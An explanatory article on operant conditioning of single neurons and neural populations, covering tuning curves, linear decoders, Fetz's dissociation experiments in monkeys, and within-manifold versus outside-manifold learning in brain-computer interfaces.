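# Operant conditioning of neural activity and what happens to a neuron's tuning

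## How a neuron's firing is rewarded, and what its tuning is

In operant conditioning of neural activity, an experimenter records from the brain of an animal or person and gives a reward whenever the recorded activity meets a set criterion. If the procedure works, the activity becomes more frequent, much as a rat presses a lever more often once doing so yields food. Rats, monkeys and people have learned to change their brain activity this way. The signals range from the firing of one cell to rhythms recorded through the scalp.

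Experimenters often choose a signal because it accompanies something else. For example, a cell in the motor cortex, the strip of brain most directly involved in voluntary movement, may fire most when the arm moves upward, and a scalp rhythm may accompany a relaxed state of mind. But the reward depends only on the signal, so this link may not last through training. A monkey that has learned to raise the firing of an "upward" cell may be preparing an upward movement every time, or it may have found another way to make the cell fire.

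### From spikes to a closed loop

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. The spikes of one neuron look much alike, so experimenters learn mostly from their timing and frequency. The firing rate is the number of spikes in a period divided by the length of that period, so twelve spikes in 0.4 seconds is a rate of 30 spikes per second. Rates differ widely between neurons. Kennedy and Cervantes (2022), in *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning*, recorded twenty neurons at once in the speech motor cortex of a paralysed man who could not speak, and found rates from about 1 to 100 spikes per second.

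To record a single neuron, an experimenter brings the tip of a fine wire electrode close enough to the cell that its spikes stand out from the background. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, drove glass-coated platinum-iridium wires into the motor cortex of monkeys and could position the tips to a thousandth of a millimetre. One electrode often picks up several cells, so software has to sort the spikes by their shape. Kennedy and Cervantes sorted theirs by measures such as the height of the peak and the area under the curve. For fast-firing cells, they also checked that no two spikes followed each other within half a millisecond, since one neuron cannot fire again that soon. Researchers call a cell identified in this way a "unit". Population activity is the list of firing rates of all the recorded neurons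 at one moment.

Conditioning places these numbers in a closed loop. The experimenter records the activity, decodes it into an output, feeds the output back to the subject, and gives a reward when the output reaches a goal. *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* (Sakurai, Song and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple case from the laboratory of Arduin and colleagues. The firing of one neuron in a thirsty rat's motor cortex controlled a motor that moved a water bottle toward the rat. The rat had to raise the neuron's firing rate above a high threshold and keep it there until the bottle came within reach. The approaching bottle was the feedback, and the water was the reward.

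Neurofeedback and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) use the same loop. In neurofeedback, people see or hear a measure of their own brain activity in real time and learn to change it. In a BCI, recorded activity moves a cursor or a robotic arm. Sakurai and colleagues regard the BCI and the conditioning of single neurons as one strategy, except that the BCI has a more elaborate formula between the neurons and the reward. The loop is closed because subjects perceive the result and can adjust. Orsborn and Carmena (2013) stress the importance of this feedback in *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*. A formula that predicts arm movements well from stored recordings does not necessarily give good control once the subject can see the cursor, because the subject's brain activity then adapts to the formula.

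### Early work on waves, evoked potentials and cells

The method is older than the BCI. In the 1960s Joe Kamiya trained people to control their alpha waves, a rhythm in the electroencephalogram (EEG, the voltage that electrodes on the scalp record). *Neurofeedback learning modifies the incidence rate of alpha spindles* recounts that his subjects first learned from feedback to tell whether their alpha was high or low, and then to enter the high state when they heard a prompt. Kamiya reported that 80% managed both, and that they described the state as pleasant, with a sense of "letting go". In *The First Communications About Operant Conditioning of the EEG* (2011), he recalls that neurofeedback began as a way to study how the EEG relates to subjective experience, not as a therapy. That early aim is close to the question here.

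In *Operant Controlled Neural Event* (1968), Stephen Fox and Alan Rudell rewarded cats for changes in the visual cortex's evoked potentials, the voltage changes that follow a stimulus such as a flash. By then, James Olds had been rewarding the firing of single cells in rats for several years; his *Operant conditioning of single unit responses* (1965) dealt with the hippocampus and the midbrain. Eberhard Fetz applied the method to single cells in the motor cortex of monkeys in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969).

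### The tuning curve

To ask whether a neuron still stands for a movement, one needs a measure of how it stood for the movement before. The usual measure is tuning: how the firing rate varies with something else, such as the direction of a reach. Georgopoulos and colleagues supplied the standard description. Their monkeys held a handle over a light at the centre of a flat surface and moved it to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on, so that the reaches covered the circle in steps of 45 degrees. For many cells the firing rate rose and fell smoothly around the circle, and a cosine described it:

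f(d) = b + m cos(d − p)

Here d is the direction of the movement and f(d) is the average firing rate for that direction. The baseline b is the mean rate over all directions, which may differ from the rate at rest. The modulation m is the peak rate minus the baseline, and the preferred direction p is the direction for which the neuron fires most.

For example, a neuron with b = 20 and m = 10 spikes per second and a preferred direction of 90 degrees (straight up) averages 30 spikes per second for upward reaches and about 27.1 for the two upper diagonals. It averages 20 for reaches to the left or right, about 12.9 for the lower diagonals, and 10 for downward reaches. The neuron therefore fires during reaches in every direction, and its rate alone doesn't identify the direction. A rate of 27.1 spikes per second fits both up-and-left and up-and-right, and the count on any one reach varies around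 the average.

Experimenters estimate the curve by ordinary least squares regression, which works because cos(d − p) equals cos p cos d + sin p sin d, so the formula is linear in cos d and sin d. For the neuron above, the coefficients of these two terms are 0 and 10. The angle of the vector (0, 10) gives the preferred direction, and its length gives the modulation. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, a recent study of cursor control, still describes cosine tuning as a standard model in the field.

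The cosine does not fit every cell. Georgopoulos and colleagues found 606 cells related to arm movement, of which 323 were active in the task. The firing of 241 of these varied in an orderly way with direction, and the cosine described about three quarters of the 241, or a little over half of the active cells. The other 283 of the 606 were silent in the task but fired when the monkey did something else with its arm, such as lifting it.

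A neuron's tuning also depends on the task. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex*, a review, notes that similar tuning appears when monkeys resist a push from various directions without moving, and that changing the arm's posture can alter it. For these reasons, some researchers doubt that preferred direction is a basic property of the motor cortex and think it is a by-product of activity more closely related to controlling muscles. If a neuron's tuning changes after conditioning, the cause could be the reward, but it could also be a change in what the animal was doing with its arm.

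### The linear decoder

A decoder is the fixed formula that turns recorded activity into an output, and the readout is the output at a given moment. Most of the decoders in this field are linear or close to it:

y = D r + c

The list r holds the firing rates, y holds the outputs, D is a table of weights with one row for each output and one column for each neuron, and c is a constant offset. Suppose the outputs are the horizontal and vertical velocity of a cursor in centimetres per second. Neuron 1 fires most for rightward movement (0 degrees), and neuron 2 is the upward cell described earlier. Both have b = 20 and m = 10. The decoder multiplies each rate by 0.5 and subtracts 10, and neuron 1 drives the horizontal velocity while neuron 2 drives the vertical.

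Now the monkey reaches at 60 degrees. Neuron 1 fires at 20 + 10 cos(60°) = 25 spikes per second, and neuron 2 at 20 + 10 cos(−30°) ≈ 28.7. The horizontal velocity is 0.5 × 25 − 10 = 2.5, and the vertical is 0.5 × 28.7 − 10 ≈ 4.3. The cursor therefore moves at 5 centimetres per second at 60 degrees, the same direction as the arm. In effect, the decoder adds up the cells' preferred directions, each weighted by the cell's firing rate minus its baseline. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* uses the same method, a weighted vector sum, to read movement direction from a whole population.

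Sakurai and colleagues note that in many BCI studies, the experimenter records neurons during real arm movements, fits the decoder to those recordings, and then lets the neurons control the cursor. This fitting makes the readout stand for a movement, but the formula still contains no term for the arm. Rates of 25 and 28.7 move the cursor at 60 degrees whether the monkey is reaching, imagining a reach, tensing its neck, or doing something else. With more neurons, more firing patterns can produce the same cursor movement. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* (Liu and Schieber, 2020), monkeys controlled a BCI with four motor cortex neurons. The two cursor velocities fix only two combinations of the four rates, so many different firing patterns would earn the same reward.

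### Four meanings of "keeps its function"

Whether a neuron keeps its function under reward sounds like one question. Papers use the phrase, or something near it, for at least four.

1. What goes with the neuron's firing while reward is on offer? The experimenter measures movement, muscle activity or reported experience during the sessions themselves, and looks at whether the upward cell still fires together with upward movement.
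2. What is the neuron's tuning in ordinary behaviour afterwards? With the reward gone, the monkey reaches to the eight lights again, and the experimenter fits b, m and p afresh.
3. What does the neuron cause? Its spikes may make a muscle contract or another cell fire. Finding out generally takes an intervention, such as stimulating the cell or silencing it.
4. What does the rest of the brain take the firing to signal? Other areas may use the upward cell's spikes to predict where the hand will be, or a visual cell's spikes in settling what the person sees. The spikes could reach the same cells as before and yet no longer lead to the same prediction or percept.

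These questions can have different answers for the same neuron, and a good experiment on one may not address the others. In *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, Fetz and Finocchio (1971) rewarded a monkey for bursts of a motor cortex cell while its arm muscles were quiet, and the monkey learned to produce them. This shows what accompanied the firing during those sessions, at least for the four muscles they recorded. It doesn't show what the firing caused, because the cell may have kept exciting a muscle's motor neurons while other cells inhibited them. Fetz and Finocchio recognized this, writing that successful dissociation "does not disprove a possible functional relation" between cell and muscle and only shows that the relation is flexible. They also held that a steady correlation is necessary for a causal link but never sufficient. Later writers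 have been less careful. Orsborn and Carmena cite this line of work as showing that volitional control can decouple a neuron from its "typical functional roles", but strictly speaking, silent muscles aren't enough to show that.

Movement complicates even the measurements made during the sessions. An animal may discover a small movement that makes the cell fire, and the reward then strengthens the movement, which increases the firing. David Hiatt tested for this in Olds's laboratory. In *Investigations of Operant Conditioning of Single Unit Activity in the Rat Brain* (1972), he rewarded rats for bursts in an arbitrarily chosen cell, then paralysed some of the successful animals with a drug that blocks the skeletal muscles. The conditioned bursts survived in all five rats with a cell in the brain stem, in one of six with a cell in the cerebellum, and in none of seven with a cell in the hippocampus,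 midbrain or superior colliculus. Hiatt concluded that most of the cells had been firing in response to feedback from movement. The groups were small, and a control with rewards given regardless of firing suggested that conditioning was probably not the only cause of the bursts. The test did not examine the cells' tuning during the rats' ordinary behaviour, or what their spikes did elsewhere in the brain.

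One control that doesn't require paralyzing the animal is to reward increases in the neuron's firing rate in one period and decreases in another. If the rate rises and falls accordingly, general excitement at the prospect of food cannot explain the changes. The lecture slides *Volitional control of neural activity and brain-computer interfaces* list this and paralysis as the two standard checks on whether control is central and voluntary, though neither shows what the animal is doing inwardly when it succeeds.

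### Four views of what reward does

Researchers have interpreted the experiments in four broad ways. The first view is that the link between a neuron and its usual movement is weak enough for reward to break, so the animal can fire the cell without making the movement. The second is that the animal searches among activity patterns it already has, within the intrinsic manifold (the few dimensions that hold most of a population's shared variation), and finds one that happens to earn the reward. The third is that learning changes the connections of the rewarded neurons in particular, once the brain has somehow identified which cells the reward depends on. The fourth is that a neuron's usual function accompanies its firing, so a person who increases the firing of a cell tied to a certain image or thought does so by having that image or thought.

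Engineers can likewise reward an artificial network based on a decoder's readout of its internal activity, hoping that whatever the readout stood for will increase with it. The brain experiments pose the same problem, and researchers have spent more than fifty years checking what happened to the signal in them.

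## The view that reward can separate a neuron from its usual function

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the motor cortex of monkeys, much of it from Eberhard Fetz and his colleagues at the University of Washington. In a 1969 experiment, reported in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, monkeys received a food pellet when a cell fired at a high rate, and they could usually hear or see how fast it was firing. After several training sessions, they could raise the firing rate of a newly recorded cell by 50 to 500 percent, which for a cell firing 10 times per second would mean an increase to between 15 and 60.

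Some researchers have concluded from results like this that voluntary control of neurons has no direct relationship to their physiological functions. *Neural representation and modulation of volitional motivation in response to escalating efforts* starts from this premise, which leaves experimenters free to reward whatever firing they like. A higher firing rate alone doesn't support such a sweeping claim, since the monkey may be repeating the movement that usually accompanies the cell's firing. To tell whether it is, an experimenter also has to record muscle activity and make the reward depend on it too.

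### One cell and the biceps

Fetz and Finocchio did this in 1971. Their monkey sat with one arm in a cast that pivoted at the elbow. When they locked the cast, the muscles could tense but the arm could not move. Wires picked up the electrical activity that goes with contraction (the electromyogram, or EMG) in the biceps and triceps, which bend and straighten the elbow, and in two muscles that bend and extend the wrist. An electrode in the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain recorded one cell at a time.

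A circuit that they called the "activity integrator" controlled the reward. It formed a weighted sum:

V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄ + a₅v₅

Here v₁ to v₄ are the EMG signals of the four muscles, and v₅ is a train of voltage pulses, one for each spike of the cell. The circuit added up V over time, with older input fading in a fraction of a second. When the total crossed a threshold, the monkey got fruit juice and the total reset to zero. A needle on a lit meter showed the monkey how close the total was to the threshold.

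This is a linear decoder with muscles among its inputs. The experimenters could make any weight positive, negative or zero, and so choose which pattern earned juice. With a positive weight on the biceps, negative weights on the other three muscles and zero on the cell, the monkey had to tense its biceps and keep the others relaxed. It had practised tasks like this for about a month before the recordings.

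Fetz and Finocchio describe in detail one cell from an eight-hour experiment. When the monkey bent its elbow, the cell's firing rate peaked about 100 milliseconds before the activity of the biceps. When the monkey tensed its biceps alone in the locked cast, the cell again began firing well before the muscle. It fired less, and less reliably, with the wrist flexor, and very little with the two extensors. The experimenters then rewarded bursts of the cell with juice, whatever the muscles did. Every burst came with some muscle activity, typically in the biceps and both wrist muscles, and the cell's activity peaked 70 milliseconds before that of the biceps. From these results alone, anyone would have called it a biceps cell.

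Fetz and Finocchio then kept the positive weight on the cell and gave all four muscles negative weights. If the threshold is 10 and a burst contributes 14, for example, the monkey gets juice when the muscles subtract 2 but not when they subtract 6. They started with small muscle weights, so that bursts with a little less EMG than usual earned juice, and raised the weights as the monkey improved. After about 15 minutes, with roughly 100 rewarded bursts and as many unrewarded ones, the monkey was firing the cell in repeated bursts with no measurable activity in any of the four muscles.

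The reverse test, which rewarded the monkey with juice for tensing its biceps while the cell stayed quiet, was less successful. Biceps activity was 300 percent higher than during the cell's rewarded bursts, but the cell's firing was only 10 percent lower. The test came after seven hours and some 3,000 rewards, when the monkey was already slowing down, and Fetz and Finocchio thought fatigue or satiation might explain the result.

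Five other cells that fired before particular muscles behaved like the first. When the monkey had to produce bursts while keeping its muscles quiet to get juice, it suppressed 80 to 100 percent of the EMG, and the bursts stayed about as strong. A companion paper by Fetz and Finocchio (1972), *Operant Conditioning of Isolated Activity in Specific Muscles and Precentral Cells*, adds two cells that had not fired with any of the four muscles. The monkey could also fire these for juice, without any recorded EMG. The evidence that a cell could fire without its associated muscles therefore came from six cells in one monkey. There was much less evidence that the monkey could use the muscles without firing the cell, which Fetz and Finocchio report testing only twice.

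According to a note in the 1971 paper, Fetz and Finocchio recorded the elbow bending last, after the monkey had learned to fire the cell with its muscles quiet. During the bending, the cell still fired before the biceps did, so the monkey seems to have gained a second way of using the cell without losing the first, at least for the rest of that session.

### What quiet muscles can prove

The biceps cell shows why Fetz and Finocchio didn't accept a steady correlation as proof of a causal link. The correlation held in every active task they tried, but disappeared within minutes once the monkey had to break it to get juice. In the 1972 paper they suggested that such correlations may depend as much on which pattern earns the reward as on any underlying connection. If a monkey always bends its elbow for juice, many cells will fire with its biceps. Some may drive the muscle, and others may be doing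 something else at the same time. Fetz and Finocchio recommended testing how stable a correlation is by rewarding the animal for breaking it.

Breaking the correlation doesn't disprove a link either, because a muscle contracts only when motor neurons in the spinal cord fire, and each motor neuron collects input from many cells in the cortex. Suppose a motor neuron needs 10 units of input to fire, and twenty cortical cells normally supply one unit each. One cell in a strong burst might supply three. If the other nineteen are quiet, the motor neuron doesn't fire and the muscle stays slack, so the EMG would show no effect even though the cell's spikes still affect the motor neuron as they always did.

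Another limitation is that Fetz and Finocchio recorded from only four muscles. A burst that occurred while all four were quiet could still have accompanied a movement of the fingers, the shoulder or the other arm. This is a real possibility because many of the cells were broadly related to movement. Of the nine cells compared with all four muscles, four fired with every one of them. Fetz and Finocchio acknowledged that they didn't know how well their recordings represented other muscles that work together with these four.

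### Cells with a known link to a muscle

A better test of what dissociation proves would start with cells that have a known effect on a muscle. Spike-triggered averaging can find them. The experimenter cuts out a short stretch of EMG around every spike of a cell, lines up thousands of these and averages them, so that unrelated activity cancels out. If the cell excites the muscle's motor neurons, a small bump remains a few milliseconds after the spike. Cells that produce such a bump are called corticomotoneuronal cells, or CM cells, because they probably connect directly to the motor neurons.

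Fetz and Cheney (1987), in *Functional relations between primate motor cortex cells and muscles*, distinguished the bump from simultaneous activity in the cell and the muscle, two things that the word "function" tends to blur. The bump is relatively fixed. It appears in the same muscles when the monkey changes its grip or wrist posture, though its size can vary. Simultaneous activity is much more flexible, even when the monkey isn't rewarded for separating the two. Many CM cells fire without their muscles when the monkey exerts a very light force or when an experimenter moves the joint. The muscles can also work without the cells. Of 23 CM cells recorded in both controlled wrist movements and a power grip, 14 showed such a dissociation. One cell's firing dropped sharply during the grip while its muscles were vigorously active.

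The biceps cell of 1971 had shown something similar before any training. It fired, with no appreciable EMG, when Fetz and Finocchio straightened the monkey's elbow for it. So the cell had already been active while the muscles were quiet before the monkey learned to produce that combination for juice, with its arm locked in place.

Ryan Eaton, a doctoral student in Fetz's laboratory, then used reward to separate CM cells from their muscles. *Operant conditioning of cortical cell and muscle response patterns* (Eaton, 2014) describes how two monkeys first pushed against a sensor with the wrist while he looked for cells with a bump 6 to 16 milliseconds after the spike. He found 24 such cells, which formed 44 cell-muscle pairs. In most pairs, the cell and muscle had similar tuning in the wrist task, with a median correlation of 0.76.

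In the next task, the cell's firing rate moved a cursor along one axis of a screen and the muscle's EMG moved it along the other. Targets in the four corners required both to be active, both to be quiet, the cell to be active without the muscle, or the muscle to be active without the cell. The monkey got fruit sauce for holding the cursor in the target, at first for 0.4 seconds and later for up to a second. The targets came in random order, so the difficult combinations weren't all tested at the end of a long day, as the reverse test had been in 1971.

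The monkeys learned both dissociations for 42 of the 44 pairs. They also learned to activate the cell and muscle together in all four pairs in which the cell's spikes suppressed the muscle. These results remove most of the doubt about the reverse direction. They also directly confirm that dissociation is not evidence against a link, because these cells affected their muscles and reward could still separate the activity of the two.

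Eaton's explanation is that a single CM cell is too weak to bring a muscle's motor units to threshold, so other inputs must supply the rest of the drive and can make up for the cell when it is quiet. An analysis of how much information cell and muscle activity carried about each other also pointed to other upstream sources. Eaton adds that a CM cell's functional role need not stay fixed, which is harder to establish. The averages that revealed the links came from the wrist task. Spike-triggered averaging needs an active muscle, so it can't show whether the effect of the cell's spikes on the motor neurons stayed the same or weakened while the muscle was quiet. A weaker effect is a real possibility, because Davidson and colleagues (2007), whom Eaton cites, described a cortical cell that affected a muscle's motor neurons during some behaviours and not others.

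### How selective the control is

*Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) tested whether monkeys control the rewarded neuron in particular or change the firing of most of the motor cortex, perhaps by becoming excited or tensing the whole body. In 38 complete experiments with two monkeys, the experimenters rewarded changes in one neuron's firing while recording another neuron in the opposite hemisphere. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but as the monkey gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no further significant change. When the experimenters switched the reward to the second neuron, the first returned to nearly its original rate.

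This is evidence against general arousal as the explanation for the learned part of the change, though arousal or attention may well explain why both neurons changed at the start. It is weaker evidence that learning can change the rewarded cell without changing cells close to it, because the two neurons were on opposite sides of the brain and mostly serve opposite sides of the body. A monkey that learned to tense its right hand would also change one and not the other. Neighbouring neurons are a stricter test, and lecture slides from the University of Washington list independent control of them among the results of Fetz and Mary Ann Baker's 1973 experiments, which suggests that the control can be quite local.

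Neighbouring neurons whose firing rates change independently can still be closely related in the timing of individual spikes. In *Synchrony between cortical neurons during operant conditioning* (1985), the experimenters recorded 125 pairs of motor cortex neurons during conditioning. In 84 pairs, or 67 percent, the two cells fired within a millisecond of each other more often than chance would predict, whether or not their firing rates rose and fell together. A decoder that uses only rates would miss this relation.

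### A paralysed wrist

The strongest evidence that a cell's original tuning need not matter comes from Moritz, Perlmutter and Fetz (2008), *Direct control of paralyzed muscles by cortical neurons*. They tested whether a cell in the motor cortex could control a muscle that had lost its nerve supply, as a treatment for spinal injury might require. They used every cell they could record clearly enough, whether or not its activity was related to the wrist.

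Two monkeys first pushed with the wrist toward eight targets so the experimenters could measure the tuning of most cells. The monkeys then practised for ten minutes moving a cursor with the firing rate of one cell, often while still pushing with the wrist. Next, the experimenters injected a local anaesthetic around the nerves to the wrist muscles. The wrist went limp and feedback from the forearm stopped, yet the monkeys kept control of the cursor with 45 of 46 cells. Hiatt's rats had lost most of their conditioned bursts under paralysis, but he paralysed all the skeletal muscles and recorded from other parts of the brain, so the two results don't contradict each other.

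In the last step, the cell's firing drove electrical stimulation of the paralysed muscles. For one cell, the current in milliamperes was

I = 0.4 × (r − 16)

where r is the firing rate in spikes per second. Below 16 there was no current, a rate of 26 gave 4 milliamperes, and the current could not go above 10. To reach a target, the monkey had to make its own limp wrist push with the right force by way of one neuron. It managed this with 44 of 45 cells. Practice lasted 66 minutes per cell on average, and in that time the monkeys went from 4.0 targets per minute to a peak of 14.1. The share of targets with an error fell from 20.7 percent to 0.8 percent.

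Moritz and colleagues then checked whether a cell's tuning for the wrist had predicted how well the monkey used the cell. The strength of the tuning accounted for a third of the variation in performance during the first ten minutes with the cursor (r² = 0.33), but only 3 percent of the variation in peak performance with the stimulated muscles, no more than chance would produce. The 9 tuned and 29 untuned cells did not differ in targets reached, errors or failed attempts. With one untuned cell, the monkey reached 18.5 targets per minute, well above the average.

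This result favors the view, because a cell's new use was unrelated to its old one. But the comparison included only nine tuned cells, so it could have missed a modest advantage for them. A cell that was not tuned to wrist movement may also have fired strongly when the monkey moved its shoulder or jaw, and the anaesthetic left those muscles free. The early cursor results are what one would expect if the monkeys began with movements they already knew. The experimenters had placed the targets for tuned cells along the preferred direction, so pushing toward the target, as in the first task, would have worked at once. With an untuned cell, the monkey had to find something else that worked, and an hour of practice may have been enough.

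### In the cage

All these monkeys sat in a chair with the head or an arm held still, which limited what they could do to make a cell fire. Eaton, Libey and Fetz (2016), in *Operant conditioning of neural activity in freely behaving monkeys with intracranial reinforcement*, compared conditioning in the chair with conditioning in the monkey's own cage. A small computer fixed to the head detected the spikes, and the reward was a weak electrical pulse to the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that animals will work to have stimulated. Periods with and without the reward alternated. Test pulses to the same site didn't make the motor cortex cells fire, so the stimulation was not driving them directly.

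In the training booth, the monkeys raised the firing of 48 of 58 cells, in some cases to more than five times the rate in unrewarded periods. In the cage, firing rose in 21 of 33 sessions, and often by only 13 to 18 percent. The experimenters also tested one cell in both places on the same day with the same settings, and the effect was again clearer in the booth. Part of the reason was the cell's unrewarded rate, which had a median of 25 spikes per second in the cage and 13 in the booth. A monkey that is climbing about is already using its motor cortex, so firing has less room to increase and the monkey has more trouble noticing which of its many actions brought the reward. The cage also had food, toys and neighbours, and the only feedback there was a faint click.

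Rewarding muscle activity in the cage worked well for almost 20 hours, so the setting didn't prevent learning in general. Eaton and colleagues suggest that a monkey may find it harder to discover the right neural activity than the right contraction there, because a motor cortex cell fires with many different movements. Their results show how far conditioning of single cells extends outside the chair, but they add little to the case that reward can separate a neuron from its usual function. The reward depended only on firing, and force at the wrist often rose with firing in the booth. The experimenters didn't record what the monkeys were doing in the cage.

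### Where the new firing comes from, and how long it lasts

A cortical neuron needs more excitation or less inhibition to raise its rate, so rewarding one cell recruits others. Eaton and colleagues note that in their own experiment the neurons that feed the rewarded cell must change too, and that in some sessions a neighbour with shared input rose or fell along with it. The experiments on dissociation rule out one source of the rewarded cell's activity, input that always accompanies contraction of the recorded muscles, but leave many others. The monkey could have been preparing a movement and holding it back, tensing a muscle that had no electrode in it, or attending to its arm. It could also have been aiming at a different movement from the one the experimenter had in mind, which is the main rival explanation of much later work with BCIs. In each case, the cell might still have its usual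 relation to what the monkey intends, even though it has lost its usual relation to the muscles.

The experiments are also short. Moritz and colleagues had their monkeys practice with the stimulator for about an hour per cell, and the monkey in the 1971 experiment separated the activity of its biceps cell from that of the muscle in 15 minutes. Learning this fast looks more like finding a way to fire the cell than like rebuilding its connections. Such short experiments can't show whether weeks of reward would change what the cell does when the monkey bends its arm.

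## The view that animals reuse activity patterns they already have

Suppose an experimenter changes a decoder so that firing in the upward cell now pushes the cursor to the left. A monkey could move the cursor left by planning an upward reach, without finding a new way to fire the cell. The cell would fire as it always has, and the monkey would get its juice reward. If the experimenter plotted the cell's firing against the position of the target, its preferred direction would appear to have turned by 90 degrees, but a plot against the movement the monkey intends would show no change.

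Researchers call this strategy re-aiming. On this view, the animal tries intentions it already has until it finds one whose normal activity earns the reward. The neuron keeps its relation to the intention, but the animal uses the intention for a new goal. This would explain how the monkey in the 1971 experiment separated its biceps cell's activity from the muscle's so quickly. If this view is right, an animal should quickly learn any decoder that its existing activity patterns can satisfy, and struggle with one that they can't.

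### The intrinsic manifold

To test this, an experimenter needs a description of the existing patterns. *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) introduces its description with a picture of three neurons. The population activity at any moment is a point in a space with three axes, one for each neuron's firing rate. Neurons 1 and 3 share an input, so they rise and fall together. Neuron 1 indirectly inhibits neuron 2, so neuron 2 tends to fall when neuron 1 rises. Because of these links, the points lie close to a flat sheet within the space, called the intrinsic manifold.

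Some invented numbers show why the sheet matters for learning. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three firing rates, each measured from its own average, and suppose that x₁ and x₃ are always equal. The patterns (6, −2, 6) and (−3, 4, −3) then lie on the sheet, and (6, −2, −6) does not. Now consider three decoders for the speed v of a cursor that moves left (negative) or right (positive):

v = x₁ + x₃

v = x₂

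v = x₁ − x₃

With v = x₁ + x₃, the pattern (6, −2, 6) moves the cursor right at a speed of 12. If the experimenter switches to v = x₂, the same pattern moves it left at 2. The monkey has to relearn the task, but it already has suitable patterns, such as (−3, 4, −3), which moves the cursor right at 4. With v = x₁ − x₃, every pattern on the sheet gives a speed of zero. To move the cursor, the monkey would have to make neurons 1 and 3 fire differently from each other, which they have never done.

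### Decoders inside and outside the manifold

Sadtler and colleagues carried out this comparison with two monkeys, J and L, and 85 to 91 units a day from the arm region of the motor cortex. Each day began with a calibration in which the monkey watched a cursor move to eight targets or steered it there itself. From these recordings they estimated the manifold by factor analysis, a statistical method that describes the units' activity as a mixture of a few shared factors:

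u = Λz + μ + noise

Here u lists the spike counts of all the units in 45 milliseconds, μ lists their averages, and z holds ten factors. The table Λ gives the weight of each factor in each unit, and each unit has its own noise. The manifold is the set of all patterns the ten factors can produce.

The decoder first estimated the ten factors from the spike counts, then turned them into the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. Sadtler and colleagues could disrupt it at either step. For a within-manifold change, they shuffled the ten factors before the velocity step, so the usual patterns still moved the cursor, but in the wrong directions. For an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the units before the factor step, so good control required combinations of firing that the units didn't normally produce.

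Monkey J made 400 attempts with the original decoder, 600 with an altered one and 200 more with the original, while monkey L made 250, 400 and 200. Each monkey had 7.5 seconds to reach each target and got juice if it succeeded. Sadtler and colleagues measured learning as the share of lost performance that each monkey regained in its best 50 attempts, counting both success rate and speed. A score of 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant full recovery.

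The analysis covered 42 sessions with within-manifold changes (28 from monkey J and 14 from monkey L) and 54 with outside-manifold changes (39 and 15). Both monkeys learned significantly more in the within-manifold sessions, where they typically regained good control. In the outside-manifold sessions their control mostly remained impaired, although they learned a few of those decoders.

The outside-manifold decoders might have been harder for some other reason, so Sadtler and colleagues chose the altered decoders so that both kinds hurt performance equally at first, lay at similar angles to the original decoder, and required similar changes in the units' preferred directions. For monkey L they also equalized the number of possible shuffles by moving units in ten groups, which gave 3,628,800 arrangements for either kind. The monkeys hardly moved their hands with any of the decoders. The preferred-direction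 control matters most because it means that a decoder's difficulty depended on whether the units had to change in combinations that were new to them, not on how much each unit had to change by itself.

When the original decoder was restored after a within-manifold session, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it, much as people are briefly clumsy after taking off distorting glasses. They showed little of this effect after an outside-manifold session, which suggests that they had learned little during it. The difference between the two kinds of session was significant in monkey J but only a trend in monkey L.

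These experiments estimated the manifold from one easy task. The best number of dimensions varied from 4 to 16 between days, averaging about 10, and Sadtler and colleagues think that a richer task would have revealed more. An incomplete estimate may be why the monkeys could learn a few of the decoders classed as outside the manifold. Errors in the estimate would shrink the difference between the two kinds of decoder, so they can't explain it. Sessions lasted only an hour or two, so the results don't show what monkeys can do with many days of training.

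### Old patterns or new ones

Learning inside the manifold can still involve new patterns. In the three-neuron example, (40, −5, 40) lies on the sheet but may be much stronger than anything the monkey has produced. Byron Yu, one of Sadtler's co-authors, and his collaborators therefore examined how activity changes within the manifold. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* describes this work for general readers. The researchers added a third monkey and analysed 48 within-manifold sessions in which control had clearly improved. In each session, they compared the last 50 successful attempts under the original decoder with the successes in the monkey's best 50-attempt stretch under the altered one.

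They considered three hypotheses. An example with two factors, a and b, can illustrate them. The original decoder is v = 2a + b and the altered one is v = a + 2b. Before the decoder is altered, a ranges from −10 to 10 and b ranges from −4 to 4 in the monkey's activity patterns. This set of patterns is the monkey's repertoire.

Under realignment, the monkey produces the new patterns that work best with the altered decoder. Since b now counts double, the monkey might raise b to 8. The pattern (10, 8) gives a speed of 26, while the best old pattern, (10, 4), gives 18.

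Under rescaling, the monkey compensates separately for the change in each factor's influence. It doubles the range of factor a, which has lost half its influence, and halves the range of factor b, which has gained influence.

Under reassociation, the monkey keeps its repertoire and uses the patterns for different goals. The pattern (3, −4) used to move the cursor right at a speed of 2 and now moves it left at 5, so the monkey produces it when the target is on the left. The cursor's top speed is only 18, because the monkey never makes the stronger patterns that realignment would add.

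To derive predictions from the hypotheses, the researchers used a computer search to find the set of patterns that would have given the best possible control in each of the eight movement directions under each hypothesis. All the predicted patterns had to lie within the manifold, keep every unit within its earlier firing range, and vary from moment to moment by a realistic amount. Under rescaling, the search had to use a rescaled repertoire, and under reassociation, it had to use the old one. The researchers used no neural recordings from after learning to make any of the three predictions.

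The researchers then measured how far the monkeys' new patterns lay from their old ones. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the measure was

change = ρ/ν − 1

where ρ is the distance from a new pattern to its neighbours among the old patterns, and ν is the average distance from an old pattern to its neighbours. If both distances are 2, the change is 0 and the new pattern fits into the old repertoire. If ρ is 5, the change is 1.5 and the monkey has done something new. The measured values were close to zero, as reassociation predicted, while realignment and rescaling predicted substantial changes.

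After learning, the monkeys still took longer to reach the targets than they had with the original decoder, by about as much as reassociation predicted. Realignment would have made them considerably faster, so they would have received juice at a higher rate. Their slower performance is good evidence that the old repertoire limited what they could do, because a monkey able to produce any pattern in the manifold would have had a reason to go beyond that repertoire.

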